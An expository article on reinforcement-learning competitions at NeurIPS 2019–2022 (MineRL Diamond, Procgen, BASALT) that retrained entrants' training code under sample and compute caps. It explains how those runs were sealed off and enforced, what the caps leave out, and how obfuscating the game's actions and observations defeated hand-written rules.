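# Competitions that retrain submitted agents from scratch under sample and compute limits

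## Why some competitions train the submissions themselves

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Reinforcement learning competitions usually rank finished agents. Each entrant trains an agent on whatever computers they have and uploads it, and the organizers score it on a test task. Between 2019 and 2022, the organizers of six contests at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, instead took each team's training code (its *learning procedure*), ran it again from the start on their own machines (*retraining*), and evaluated the resulting agent. Retraining usually began from random weights, meaning a neural network that has learned nothing yet, but in the 2022 contest entrants built on a network that already had some skill at the game. The organizers also fixed in advance how much computing the run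 could use (the *compute cap*) and, in most of the contests, how much experience the agent could learn from (the *sample cap*).

An agent's policy is the rule, nearly always a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into its next action. An environment sample, or frame, is one step of observing and acting. An episode is a single attempt at the task. The reward is a number the environment returns when the agent makes progress, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode. When rewards are too rare to find by chance, a team can also train on demonstrations, which are recordings of people playing. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run or a generated game level.

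### What the score of a trained agent leaves out

An uploaded agent's score depends on several things that nobody can determine from the agent itself, most obviously the compute used to train it. *NeurIPS 2019 Competition* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021), the proposal for the first of these contests, cites OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from more than 11,000 years' worth of play, and raises the concern that a shrinking part of the field can reproduce such results, let alone improve on them. Access to compute is also unequal within competitions. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest with two tracks on the same task, one with retraining and one open to any method and any hardware. The winner of the open track trained on 2.5 billion frames, about three hundred times what the retraining track allowed. The rules permitted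 this, but a high score reached that way is weak evidence that the method is a good one.

Choosing among random seeds is a less obvious problem. If a team runs the same training code with twenty seeds and uploads the best agent, that agent's score overstates what the code normally produces. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes two related practices: training on a hand-picked set of generated worlds, and searching at large scale through the settings a designer chooses before training. Both make the result hard for others to reproduce.

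Entrants also sometimes withhold their training code. If a team submits only the code that runs the finished agent, the organizers cannot check the team's account of how the agent learned, or whether it learned the behaviour at all. A person may have written parts of the behaviour by hand (*hard-coding*), or added extra rewards that lead the agent along a route the designer already knew (*reward shaping*).

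Entrants have good reason to combine hand-written rules with learning. In Minecraft, the block-building game used in five of the six contests, crafting an item means choosing one particular action once the ingredients are in hand. A programmer can write that as a single if-then statement, as Kanervisto and colleagues note, while a learning agent reaches that point at most once per episode and so has little to learn from. Finding a tree and walking up to it is awkward to program but easier to learn. The runner-up in the 2021 open track, a team named X3, therefore used a hand-written decision tree for every stage of the task except chopping trees, which the agent learned by imitation. This is sensible engineering, but it gives researchers very little information about learning.

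Whether this is a defect depends on the contest's purpose. Guss, Milani and colleagues concede that in robotics or self-driving, solving the task matters more than the algorithm developed along the way, so a scripted agent that works is a good result. But a diamond in Minecraft has no value in itself. The game stands in for other problems, and if the method does not carry over to them, the contest has produced nothing useful. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), who organized the latest of the six contests, write in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that in this field there is usually some way to place high on the leaderboard without following the intent of the competition.

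### Scoring the learning procedure instead

One older remedy was to keep the leaderboard as it was and add a separate track in which a jury judged the novelty of the research. *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions* (Houghton, Milani and colleagues, 2020), a short workshop paper by organizers of the first MineRL contest, calls that remedy subjective. It proposes instead that organizers run each submitted learning procedure themselves and rank it by the agent it produces.

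The argument for retraining submissions is roughly that organizers can then enforce the limits on samples and computing time themselves instead of trusting entrants to follow them. Retraining also means that people who did not write the code have reproduced the result at least once. The organizers can run the training in a *held-out environment*, a version of the task that entrants have never seen, so that code fitted too closely to the public version does badly. Tight limits also encourage methods that learn from few samples, which a group without a data centre can use and which might suit a real robot, where every sample takes time and causes wear.

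Retraining addresses some of these problems better than others. It deals with unlimited compute and undisclosed training code almost by definition. It partly deals with selected seeds, since the entrant no longer picks the winning run, but a single successful retraining shows only that the code can produce a good agent, not how often it does. Retraining does not remove hand-written rules or shaped rewards, because any that are in the training code run again on the organizers' machines. Houghton and colleagues say at one point that retraining prevents entrants from hand-crafting policies, but in their closing lessons they say only that it limits the exploitation of knowledge about the environment. The weaker claim is the correct one, and the MineRL organizers also relied on written rules and on people reading the code.

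Kanervisto and colleagues admit that retraining submissions is expensive for organizers, which may be why so few competitions do it. They compare their contest with three others built on generated levels and find that only one, the 2020 Procgen competition, both limited the samples and retrained the agents.

### Two test beds: ObtainDiamond and Procgen

The MineRL Diamond competitions of 2019, 2020 and 2021 all used the ObtainDiamond task. The agent starts at a random place in a randomly generated Minecraft world with an empty inventory, and has to get a diamond. It sees a 64 by 64 pixel first-person image and a list of the items it carries. Twenty times per second of game time, it chooses whether to turn the view, walk, hit, place a block, craft or smelt. The episode ends when the agent dies, when it gets the diamond, or after 18,000 steps, which is fifteen minutes of play.

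To mine a diamond in Minecraft, an agent needs an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ingots, which require ore and a furnace to smelt it in, and so on back to the first log. An agent that acts at random will almost never obtain a diamond. The organizers therefore supplied more than 60 million recorded frames of human play as demonstrations and gave a reward for each milestone along the way, once per episode. The running total below assumes that the agent collects the items in the order listed.

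| Milestone | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

An entry's score is its average total over 100 or 200 episodes, depending on the year. The scale is steep because Kanervisto and colleagues wanted an agent that sometimes gets close to the diamond to outrank one that reliably collects the early items. The drawback is that very different agents can have nearly the same average. An agent that reaches stone in every episode and never goes further averages 35, and an agent that achieves nothing in fifteen of every sixteen episodes but makes an iron pickaxe in the other one averages almost the same.

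Procgen, which Cobbe and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, is a set of 16 small video games. A program generates a new level for each episode, choosing the layout, the artwork, and where and when the other characters appear, so an agent gains little by memorizing a level. For the 2020 competition, the organizers wrote four more games (caterpillar, gemjourney, hovercraft and safezone) and kept them secret. Because the games score on different scales, Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, converted each result R to (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin), where Rmin and Rmax are approximate lower and upper bounds for that game. This put every result between about 0 and 1, so the organizers could average across games.

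### Two rounds, or training everything

The MineRL organizers could not retrain every entry to ObtainDiamond, because Minecraft runs slowly and one training run takes days. They therefore split the competition into two rounds. The first was open to anyone. Teams trained their own agents and uploaded them, and the organizers scored them as submitted. In the second round, finalists uploaded their learning procedures, and the organizers used these to train the agents themselves.

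*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition's first year. In round one, each team could make up to 25 submissions and handed over its source code at the end. A committee then read each team's best submission, and the 13 highest-scoring teams that had followed the rules advanced. (The proposal had planned for 20, and Houghton and colleagues wrote of ten.) In round two, each finalist could submit up to five learning procedures, and the organizers trained each one from random weights. Only a team's best result counted towards the final ranking. The best of five still tends to overstate a team's typical result, though less than the best of the many attempts a team could make at home.

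The organizers used two rounds for budget reasons. Because they fixed the number of finalists, the hardware and the training time beforehand, they knew what the contest would cost before it opened and did not have to limit entry to the first round. In 2020 they advanced every team that scored above zero, which was 36 of the 95 teams.

Round one is the weak spot of this arrangement because it ranks agents that teams trained out of the organizers' sight. A team that quietly exceeded the limits could take a finalist's place from one that had not. To catch this, the 2019 proposal called for retraining the leading entries at the end of round one and comparing them with the uploaded agents, but the retrospective describes only the reading of code. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan for a short test run of each team's training code during round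 one. Such a test can show that the code exists and starts, but not that it produced the uploaded agent.

The Procgen organizers trained every submission, from the warm-up round onwards. They had little choice for the secret games, because each entry trained a separate agent for each game and teams could not train one for a game they had never seen. For those games, they could submit only a learning procedure. Secret levels of a known game do not require retraining, because entrants can submit an agent already trained on that game. In the 2019 Obstacle Tower Challenge, according to Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release*, entrants had access to one hundred versions of a generated tower, and the company tested their trained agents on others.

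It also helped that Procgen games need little compute, so training took hours rather than days. This let the organizers test on more games each round. The warm-up used one game, round one used three public games and one secret game, and round two used six public games and all four secret ones. Secret games made up half the score in rounds one and two. The ten best teams were then evaluated on all 20 games, with three separate training runs. Sources disagree on how those runs were combined into one score. According to the contest page on AIcrowd, the platform that ran the submissions, the runs would be averaged, but Mohanty and colleagues report taking the highest. The difference matters for the reason given above about seeds.

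In 2021 members of the MineRL group started a sister contest, BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), with four Minecraft tasks such as finding a cave or building a waterfall. These tasks have no reward function, so people compare videos of the agents. Retraining played a smaller role in this contest. Judges ranked the agents that teams had uploaded, and the organizers retrained the entries in line for a prize to see whether the new agents behaved like the old ones (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*).

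| Year | Competition | Task | What the organizers retrained | Account by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MineRL Diamond | ObtainDiamond | Learning procedures of the round-two teams | Milani and colleagues, 2020 |
| 2020 | MineRL Diamond | ObtainDiamond | Learning procedures of the round-two teams | Guss and colleagues |
| 2020 | Procgen | 16 public and 4 held-out games | Every submission | Mohanty and colleagues |
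| 2021 | MineRL Diamond | ObtainDiamond | Round-two entries in the research track; nothing in the open track | Kanervisto and colleagues |
| 2021 | BASALT | Four tasks with human judges | Entries in contention for a prize | Shah and colleagues |
| 2022 | BASALT | The same four tasks | The finalists' entries | Milani and colleagues, 2023 |

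## How a retraining run works and how its limits are enforced

AIcrowd ran the submission system for both the MineRL and Procgen competitions, and retraining worked in much the same way in each. The organizers' machines ran each team's own training code. Much of the system existed to prevent that code from downloading an already trained agent, containing one, or reading game data that a player can't see.

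### From repository to score

Each team kept its code in a repository (a folder with a record of every earlier version) on AIcrowd's servers, along with a list of the software packages the code needed. AIcrowd's system used the code and the list to build a Docker image, a bundle of a program and everything it depends on, so that a learning procedure that ran on the team's computer would also run on the organizers'. In the 2019 proposal, Guss and colleagues call this packaging one of the most time-consuming and frustrating jobs for participants. AIcrowd accepted the list in several common formats to make packaging easier.

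The organizers also specified in advance which file trains the agent and which file plays the game with it, so that the system could run each one. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020*, a sample entry for that year's MineRL competition, has train.py for training, test.py for playing, and a folder of weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. The system ran test.py in round one, using weights the team had trained itself, and train.py in round two. Procgen teams needed both files to work from their first submission because the organizers trained every entry.

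To submit, a team put a tag on one version of its repository, which set off the rest automatically. A retraining run then goes roughly as follows:

1. The system deletes every file above a certain size from the submitted code, because a large file might hold a trained network.
2. It builds the image and starts it as a container, a running copy walled off from the rest of the machine, on hardware that the organizers have chosen.
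3. It calls the training file. The learning procedure now has the simulator, the demonstrations if the contest provides any, and a fixed number of hours.
4. The learning procedure saves the trained network to a file, called a checkpoint.
5. The system starts the playing file, loads the checkpoint and plays the scoring episodes.
6. It posts the score on the leaderboard.

Mohanty and colleagues report that each training phase in the Procgen competition had to produce a checkpoint. The system passed this checkpoint to the scoring phase, where the agent played 1,000 randomly drawn levels of the game it had just trained on.

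Scoring an agent can also take millions of frames. A MineRL episode can last 18,000 frames, so 100 episodes can take 1.8 million, and the 200 episodes used in 2020 could take 3.6 million. In the 2020 proposal, Guss and colleagues had planned for 500 episodes, which could have taken nine million frames, more than they allowed for training.

In 2021, finalists could submit code for retraining at most once every two weeks, according to the rules on AIcrowd. Limiting submissions reduces the load on the organizers' machines. It also makes it harder for teams to fit their code to the hidden version of the game by trial and error, since they learn a little about that version from each score. Guss and colleagues give the second reason for limiting round-two submissions.

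Runs also failed for mundane reasons. In the forum thread *File too large* (November 2019), a team reports that its training phase ended with a "File too large" error, although its uploaded package was under 4 MB. The team asks whether the checkpoint, which would be larger than 30 MB, caused the error. The thread also mentions an overlong file name as a possible cause, since that can produce the same message. Someone with access to the system then reran the submission with more detailed error output. The team could not find the cause alone because it could not inspect the machine that ran its submission.

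### Sealing off the run

Milani and colleagues evaluated the 2019 entries in complete network isolation so that malicious code could not leak information. With a network connection, an entry could send out the organizers' hidden artwork and recordings, which the team could use to prepare its next submission. It could also download a trained agent at the start of the run, which would defeat the purpose of retraining.

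Printed output can also leak information, because a training program can print anything it receives, including an image from the hidden version of the game written out as numbers. In their account of the 2020 competition, Guss and colleagues report that teams could read their logs when a submission failed, but that the organizers withheld logs from sensitive phases of the evaluation. As a result, a team whose code breaks during such a phase may never see which line failed.

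The organizers also had to stop submitted code from reading hidden information in the game. Minecraft tracks blocks that the player cannot see, including diamonds, and a program running beside it might be able to read them from memory or disk. The 2021 rules allowed an agent to interact with the simulator only through its "step" function, which takes one action and returns the next observation and reward, and banned extracting any other information. Kanervisto and colleagues enforced the ban by running Minecraft in a separate container that the participants' code could not enter.

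This arrangement also helps enforce the sample cap. If every frame has to pass through one function, the organizers can count frames there instead of relying on a counter in the team's code. Milani and colleagues found the limits on samples and training time easy to enforce because both are simple quantities.

### Keeping trained weights out

A team could defeat the purpose of retraining by hiding an already trained network in its submission. The training file would run for a while, discard the result, and save the hidden network as its checkpoint. To make this harder, the 2019 organizers had their system delete every file larger than 4 MB from the code submitted in round two.

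A network usually stores each of its weights, or parameters, as a 32-bit number, which takes four bytes, so a 4 MB file holds about a million parameters. The team in the forum thread expected a checkpoint of more than 30 MB, enough for at least seven and a half million parameters, so its network would not have fit in one permitted file.

The network's weights would have fitted into about eight files. Milani and colleagues give a size limit for each file but none for the whole repository, so a team could have split its weights across files and reassembled them at the start of the run. It could also have stored each weight in 16 bits, which would have lost some precision but doubled the number of weights a file could hold. The size filter is best seen as a simple first barrier that stops careless or lazy teams. A team that got past it would still have broken a written rule, and its code would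 have needed odd-looking lines to reassemble the network. The changed version of the game would also have made old weights less useful.

The file-size limit varied. In the 2019 proposal, Guss and colleagues planned to remove files above 15 MB between the rounds and above 30 MB during the second round, but the organizers then settled on 4 MB. The 2020 proposal gives the limit as 15 MB in its description of the procedure but 30 MB in its list of rules. The 2021 rules set it at 30 MB, enough for about 7.5 million parameters in a single file.

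The organizers meant to exclude only networks that had already learned the game. Under the 2019 proposal's definition of training "from scratch", a run may not carry over any information from earlier training, through saved weights or otherwise. But the proposal also allows exceptions to the block on network access so that teams can download the pretrained models, typically for image recognition, that come with PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two most widely used neural-network libraries. The two passages are consistent only if "earlier training" means earlier training on the competition's task or data.

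By 2021 the rules explicitly allowed a team to start from a pretrained model if it was publicly available by 5 June and had not been trained on the MineRL recordings or any other Minecraft data. The date presumably kept teams from training a model for the contest, publishing it, and downloading it during the run. The rules gave models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as an example, and added "Don't abuse this." For models outside the popular libraries, a team could ask for a further exception to the network block, which AIcrowd decided case by case.

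SneakySquids, which came third in the 2021 research track (the one with retraining), used a public model for much more than image recognition. It built its agent on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on text from the web. Even the smallest version of GPT-2 has over a hundred million parameters, far more than a 30 MB file can hold, so the team needed the permission to use public models. The team fine-tuned GPT-2, which means it continued the model's training, on the demonstrations. It used behavioural cloning, in which the network learns to predict what a human player did next. The agent chose each action based on the last ten seconds of play. An image network, which the team trained along with the rest, turned each frame into input for GPT-2.

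Kanervisto and colleagues report the team's finding that a model pretrained on English prose, which has no obvious relevance to Minecraft, learned faster and scored higher than networks of similar design that started from random weights. The earlier training therefore helped, but neither the sample cap nor the compute cap counts it. The run still qualified as retraining from scratch under the 2021 rules. The agent had no prior training in Minecraft, and anyone could have downloaded the same starting point, so the result remains reproducible. However, it does not measure what a blank network can learn in four days.

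### The caps in numbers

All four competitions below allowed eight million environment samples, but their time limits and hardware differed considerably. The last column is the time limit divided by the sample limit.

| Competition | Sample cap | Compute cap | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL Diamond 2019 | 8 million frames | 144 hours on Azure NC6 and NC12 machines | 65 milliseconds |
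| MineRL Diamond 2020 | 8 million frames | 4 days on one NVIDIA P100 | 43 milliseconds |
| MineRL Diamond 2021, research track | 8 million frames | 4 days on one NVIDIA K80 | 43 milliseconds |
| Procgen 2020 | 8 million steps per game; in the generalization track, from 200 levels only | 2 hours per game on one NVIDIA V100 | 0.9 milliseconds |

The P100, K80 and V100 are graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training a neural network. The K80 is the oldest and slowest of them, so the four-day cap in 2021 allowed less computation than the four-day cap in 2020.

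The training limits for 2019 differ between sources. The proposal gives four days on a machine with one P100 GPU, although its rule for round one gives two days. The retrospective by Milani and colleagues gives six days on Azure NC6 and NC12 machines, and is the better guide because it was written after the event. Slower machines may explain the longer time, since the proposal specified the second version of the NC6 and the retrospective lists the original, which had older processors. The retrospective also lists two machine types of different sizes, so the finalists may not all have had the same hardware.

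Guss and colleagues chose the 2020 budget as an upper bound on what consumer hardware could do. In Microsoft's *MineRL sample-efficient reinforcement learning challenge*, Stephanie Milani, one of the organizers, describes the caps as a step towards levelling the playing field.

Eight million frames is not much by the standards of the field. At Minecraft's 20 frames a second, it comes to about 111 hours of play. (Milani and colleagues round this to 110 hours, and Guss and colleagues give 114.) The 2019 proposal cites well-known algorithms that needed between 44 million and over 200 million frames to match human players at Atari games, which are far simpler than Minecraft.

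The budget of eight million frames allows about 444 full-length episodes, which Kanervisto and colleagues round to 450. An agent that dies early gets more episodes, but they end before the later stages of the task. An agent that always survives to the time limit can earn the reward for a wooden pickaxe at most 444 times in the whole run.

### Which cap runs out first

To get more from its run, a team needs to know whether it will run out of frames or time first. The simulator takes *s* seconds to produce one frame, and the learning procedure spends an average of *u* seconds per frame choosing actions and adjusting the network. If simulation and learning alternate, using all *N* permitted frames takes *N* × (*s* + *u*) seconds. The compute cap ends the run first if this exceeds the permitted time *T*, or equivalently if *s* + *u* exceeds *T*/*N*, which is the last column of the table.

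MineRL's simulator runs at no more than 300 frames a second, according to Kanervisto and colleagues, so *s* is about 3.3 milliseconds. At that speed the full eight million frames take 7.4 hours, less than a tenth of the four days allowed in 2020 and 2021. That leaves about 88 hours for learning, or 40 milliseconds per frame. A procedure that makes a few quick adjustments per frame will reach the sample cap long before the time limit, but one that repeatedly reuses its stored experience or trains a large network can run out of time first. Running several simulators in parallel, or running a simulator while the network learns, would make the sample cap a little more likely to be reached first.

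The organizers more or less intended this. When frames are scarce and time is fairly plentiful, a team gains by learning more from each frame. But teams could run short of time in MineRL too. JBR_HSE, which came fourth in 2021, first trained a set of small policies by imitation and then used reinforcement learning to choose among them. Giving the imitation stage more data improved the small policies but left less time for reinforcement learning.

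Procgen differed in this respect because it allowed two hours for eight million steps. That leaves 0.9 milliseconds per step for everything, so a procedure can only keep up by running many copies of the game at once; Team Gamma ran 112. Several of the ten finalists describe choices they made because time was short. João Schapke, who came second in the track for learning from few samples, found his original algorithm too slow because it reused old experience in a second phase, so he rebuilt it to have many copies of the game feed a single learner. TRI, the winner of both tracks, used a smaller version of its algorithm for computational reasons. Mohanty and colleagues report that recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, slowed training too much. Adding secondary learning tasks made agents worse, possibly because the extra work left time for fewer training steps.

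One Procgen finalist, ttom, got close to his final performance in every game after four million steps, so the second half of the sample budget added little to his entry. A contest with exactly the same sample cap as MineRL can therefore, in practice, reward fast computation at least as much as sample efficiency.

In the generalization track, Procgen also limited the variety of the samples. An entry had to take its eight million steps from only 200 levels of each game, then play 1,000 levels drawn at random. Every entry scored lower under this limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, TRI's average score fell from 0.77 with unlimited levels to 0.61 with 200, and the organizers' baseline fell from 0.37 to 0.20. The ranking also changed, with Schapke dropping from second to eighth and the team MSRL rising from seventh to second. The amount of experience in eight million steps therefore depends on how much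 the steps differ from one another.

### Why skipped frames count

At 20 decisions a second, an agent in Minecraft mostly repeats its previous action. Teams therefore often use frame skipping, in which the agent chooses an action once and holds it for several frames. The 2019, 2020 and 2021 rules allowed this, but every skipped frame counted against the eight-million-frame limit.

If the eight-million-frame limit had counted only frames on which the agent made a decision, an agent that acted on every fourth frame could have played through 32 million frames of Minecraft, and one that held each action for ten frames could have played through 80 million. The limit would then have depended on a setting that each team chose. WinOrGoHome, the winner of the 2021 open track, trained its agent on 2.5 billion frames, or 625 million without the skipped ones, because the agent looked at only every fourth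 frame.

Frame skipping remained useful under the strict count. It gave agents no extra experience, but it made learning easier by reducing the number of decisions between the start of an episode and a reward. In 2020 the team NoActionWasted had its network predict how long to hold each action and reported a significant benefit.

### Demonstrations and tuning fall outside the caps

The sample cap covers only the frames that the agent collects during retraining, not the recorded human play. At 20 frames a second, the 60 million demonstration frames amount to about 833 hours, seven and a half times what the agent could play under the cap, although the recordings are spread over seven Minecraft tasks. A learning procedure can also go through the recordings as often as time allows.

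Some of the best entries never used the simulator during training. The second-placed team in 2019, mc_rl, learned entirely from recorded demonstrations, as did the teams in second and third place in 2021. These entries were limited only by the compute cap and the supply of demonstrations, not by the sample cap. They count as sample-efficient under the competition's definition, though the label is slightly odd because they used none of the samples that the definition counts. In 2020 the organizers ran a separate track for procedures that used only demonstrations, but they dropped it the following year because participants tended to combine imitation with reinforcement learning anyway.

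Leaving the demonstrations out of the count is defensible if recordings are easier to get than practice. Guss and colleagues argue that gathering demonstrations is practical for many problems. Houghton and colleagues are more guarded, noting that having experts label demonstrations is generally too expensive. They instead collected recordings from the public and graded them by simple measures such as time to completion, which worked because Minecraft has many players. Someone applying one of these methods to a warehouse robot has no such crowd to draw on, and would spend more on the 833 hours of demonstrations than on the practice.

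The other omission is the tuning that teams do before they submit their code, which seems to me more serious for what the competitions claim to measure. A learning procedure has many settings that a person picks in advance, such as how much the network changes with each update or how heavily the agent discounts distant rewards. Teams find good values by training many agents with different settings on their own machines and comparing the results. The organizers then retrain the procedure once with the best settings. Those settings reflect what the team learned from all its earlier runs, but the frames used in those runs don't count toward the sample limit.

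Almost all the Procgen participants tuned their settings in this way, and Mohanty and colleagues report that it improved performance significantly. The clearest example is MSRL, a team from Microsoft Research, which kept PPO, the standard algorithm that the organizers had supplied as a baseline. The team adjusted the size of the network, added a common penalty on large weights, and used an automated search on Microsoft's cloud to tune all the algorithm's settings. These changes raised the score in the generalization track from the baseline's 0.20 to 0.53, enough for second place. Most of the improvement thus came from a search outside the budget.

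For MineRL the same search would have been very slow, because a full training run could take four days. The 2020 schedule gave teams a little over 80 days before the end of round one, so a team with one permitted machine could complete about 20 full runs, while a team with 20 such machines could complete 400. The caps make the final run equal for everyone but do not reduce this inequality. Kanervisto and colleagues note that the simulator is so slow that thorough tuning takes a large amount of compute, and that a researcher who wrote a simplified Minecraft-like game was able to compare algorithms in more depth.

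Tuning has limits, because settings found on the public version of a game must also work on the hidden version, and in Procgen on the secret games. A learning procedure could also search for good settings during retraining, but those frames count toward the limit. If it split the budget equally among five settings, each would get only 1.6 million frames, or 89 full episodes of Minecraft. Few teams would do this when they can search at home without using any of the frame budget.

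The sample cap covers only the experience needed to train an agent with a finished recipe, not the experience used to find that recipe. The eight million figure is therefore reliable for rerunning the winning entry, but anyone who has to tune the method again for a new problem should expect to need several times as many samples, perhaps far more.

### The diamond task under these limits

No retrained agent obtained a diamond in any of the three MineRL Diamond competitions. The best retrained entry of 2021, by the team X3, averaged 76.97 points, about the score of an agent that always makes a furnace and sometimes a stone pickaxe.

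In the open track of the same year, WinOrGoHome's agent averaged 645.55 points and found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. The diamonds contributed about 215 points to that average. An agent without an iron pickaxe can score at most 291 in an episode, so the agent must have made one in more than half of its episodes to average the other 430 points. The team also entered the research track with a different method, which only imitated human players, and scored 22.97.

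The 2.5 billion frames used for the open-track result equal almost four years of continuous play. A single simulator running at full speed would take 96 days to generate them.

WinOrGoHome had other advantages besides more frames. It cut the agent's choices to 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense, and designed more elaborate rewards, all of which the research track prohibited. Kanervisto and colleagues blame the lack of diamonds in the research track on several things, including the rarity of the crucial crafting steps and the slowness of the simulator. They concede that eight million frames might be too few for high performance. Nobody tried to separate these causes by, for example, training the open-track agent on eight million frames or a research-track agent on 2.5 billion.

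Researchers have since worked on the diamond task outside these competitions, with agents such as DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 (both 2025). Comparing these results with the competition entries requires knowing the number of frames (including skipped frames), the amount of recorded play the agent learned from, and any changes the researchers made to the game.

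## Changing the environment before retraining

Retraining reruns any hand-written rules along with the rest of the code. Suppose a team's code includes the rule "if the agent has a log and no planks, craft planks". On the organizers' machines, the agent earns the same two points as an agent that learned to craft planks, so the organizers can't distinguish the two by score.

The organizers therefore changed the game before retraining the agents. A learning procedure gets its data from the changed game and can adapt to it. A fixed rule written for the old version will fail if it depends on something that changed, so the entry scores badly even if nobody finds the rule in the code. This only works on rules that depend on what the organizers changed, and it also penalizes legitimate entries tuned too closely to the public version.

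### New artwork and re-rendered recordings

In 2019 the MineRL organizers changed the artwork and the actions for round two. Minecraft draws its blocks with a set of images called a texture pack, and swapping the pack changes how the world looks but not how it works. Milani and colleagues gave the teams one alternative pack to test whether their methods worked with unfamiliar artwork, and withheld another for retraining. An early version of the contest proposal, *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), had set out this plan, with separate versions of the game and the recordings for development, validation and evaluation.

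New textures break rules that rely on appearance. Team X3's entry in the 2021 open track used typical rules of this kind. According to Kanervisto and colleagues, the team wrote colour masks by hand to recognize certain blocks and to keep the agent from dying, which the open track allowed. The masks would probably have picked out the wrong things if the blocks had been recoloured.

Changing the game but not the demonstrations would have been unfair to teams that used them, because their agents would have learned from images of the old artwork and then had to play in a world that looked different. Houghton and colleagues avoided this by recording human play in a form that a computer can replay. They replayed the actions in a game with the new artwork and captured the video, which gave them a second set of demonstrations with the same play and different images. Both sets were full size because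 they did not have to split the recordings into public and private halves.

The rule about planks still works when textures change, because it depends on the inventory, which the agent received as plain numbers. The other change in 2019, a perturbed action space, came closer to breaking rules of that kind. Guss and colleagues, in their account of the 2020 contest, describe the round-two changes of both years as remapped textures, randomized action effects and altered game dynamics. A script that presses a fixed series of buttons should fail in such a game.

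Despite these changes, all nine of the top teams in 2019 simplified the task for their agents by reducing the set of actions, for instance by removing those that human experts almost never took. Elytra, in eighth place, let the camera turn in only one direction. CraftRL, in fourth, combined single actions into longer ones and trained a controller to choose among them. Milani and colleagues concluded that competitors had put a great deal of effort into shaping the actions with their own knowledge of the game. For the next contest, they planned to remove the actions' names and shuffle them at random, with each old action corresponding to exactly one new one, but they built something more elaborate.

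### Replacing the inventory and the actions with vectors

From 2020, agents in contests with retraining still saw the game's image, but they received a vector of 64 numbers between −1 and 1 instead of a readable inventory. Rather than choosing named actions such as "forward" or "craft planks", they had to output another vector of 64 numbers, which the system translated into an action.

The organizers made this code with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder, *g*, turns a readable inventory or action into a vector, and the decoder, *f*, turns a vector back into readable form. They trained separate codes for observations and actions. During play, an encoder converts the game's inventory for the agent, and a decoder converts the agent's output for the game. The code is random, so a number's meaning can't be inferred from its position in the vector.

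Guss and colleagues trained each pair of networks to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = E_y [ d(f(g(y)), y) + Hinge(g(y), Z) ] + E_z [ Hinge(f(z), X) ]

Here *X* is the set of valid actions (or observations), and *Z* is the set of all vectors of 64 numbers between −1 and 1. E_y is the average over examples *y* drawn from *X*, and E_z is the average over points *z* drawn uniformly from *Z*.

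The reconstruction loss, d(f(g(y)), y), measures how far an action is from the result of encoding and then decoding it. The distance d is the squared difference for continuous quantities, such as how far to turn the view, and cross-entropy for discrete choices. Cross-entropy is large when the decoder gives the right choice a low probability. If two different actions shared a vector, the decoder could get at most one of them right, so a reconstruction loss near zero means that different actions have different vectors. It also means that every action has a vector, so the agent can still choose any of them.

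Hinge(g(y), Z) penalizes the encoder by the total amount that the numbers in its output fall outside the range −1 to 1. If one number in a vector is 1.3, another is −1.1, and the other 62 are within range, the penalty is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. This keeps the observations on a known scale, so a team can prepare them for a neural network without knowing what they represent.

Hinge(f(z), X) instead starts from random points in the box, decodes them, and penalizes any result that is not a valid action. As a result, almost any vector the agent outputs within the box decodes to a valid action. Without this term, the decoder would have been trained only on vectors that the encoder produces, and a learning agent, which constantly tries other vectors, might have triggered invalid actions.

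The organizers trained both codes to an error of at most 10⁻¹². The box needs at least as many dimensions as the space it encodes, or different actions would have to share vectors. They chose 64 dimensions because that was enough for Minecraft's actions and inventory but few enough for a learning algorithm to make progress within the compute cap. They call the code volume-preserving, although none of the three terms enforces that directly.

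A learning procedure written for this interface takes an image and 64 numbers as input and outputs 64 numbers. It doesn't need any reference to Minecraft, so the organizers can change the underlying code and run the same procedure again. According to AIcrowd's contest page, round-two training in 2020 would use re-rendered private recordings and a private version of the game, with matching changes to the actions and observations in both.

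### A crafting rule on readable and obfuscated data

Making a crafting table takes four planks. The readable version of the game provides item counts and named actions, so a programmer can write a rule that chooses "craft crafting table" whenever the agent has at least four planks and no crafting table. The rule never fails and requires no training.

In the obfuscated version, the agent might receive (0.12, −0.58, 0.07, …) when it holds three planks and (0.31, −0.22, 0.40, …) when it holds four (these numbers are made up). The encoder mixes all the inventory items together, so no single number gives the plank count, and picking up a stone may change the same numbers. The programmer therefore has no plank count to compare with four, and doesn't know which action vector means "craft a table". *SEIHAI* (2021), a paper on the entry by the 2020 team HelloWorld, describes the obfuscated task as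 more complex for this reason.

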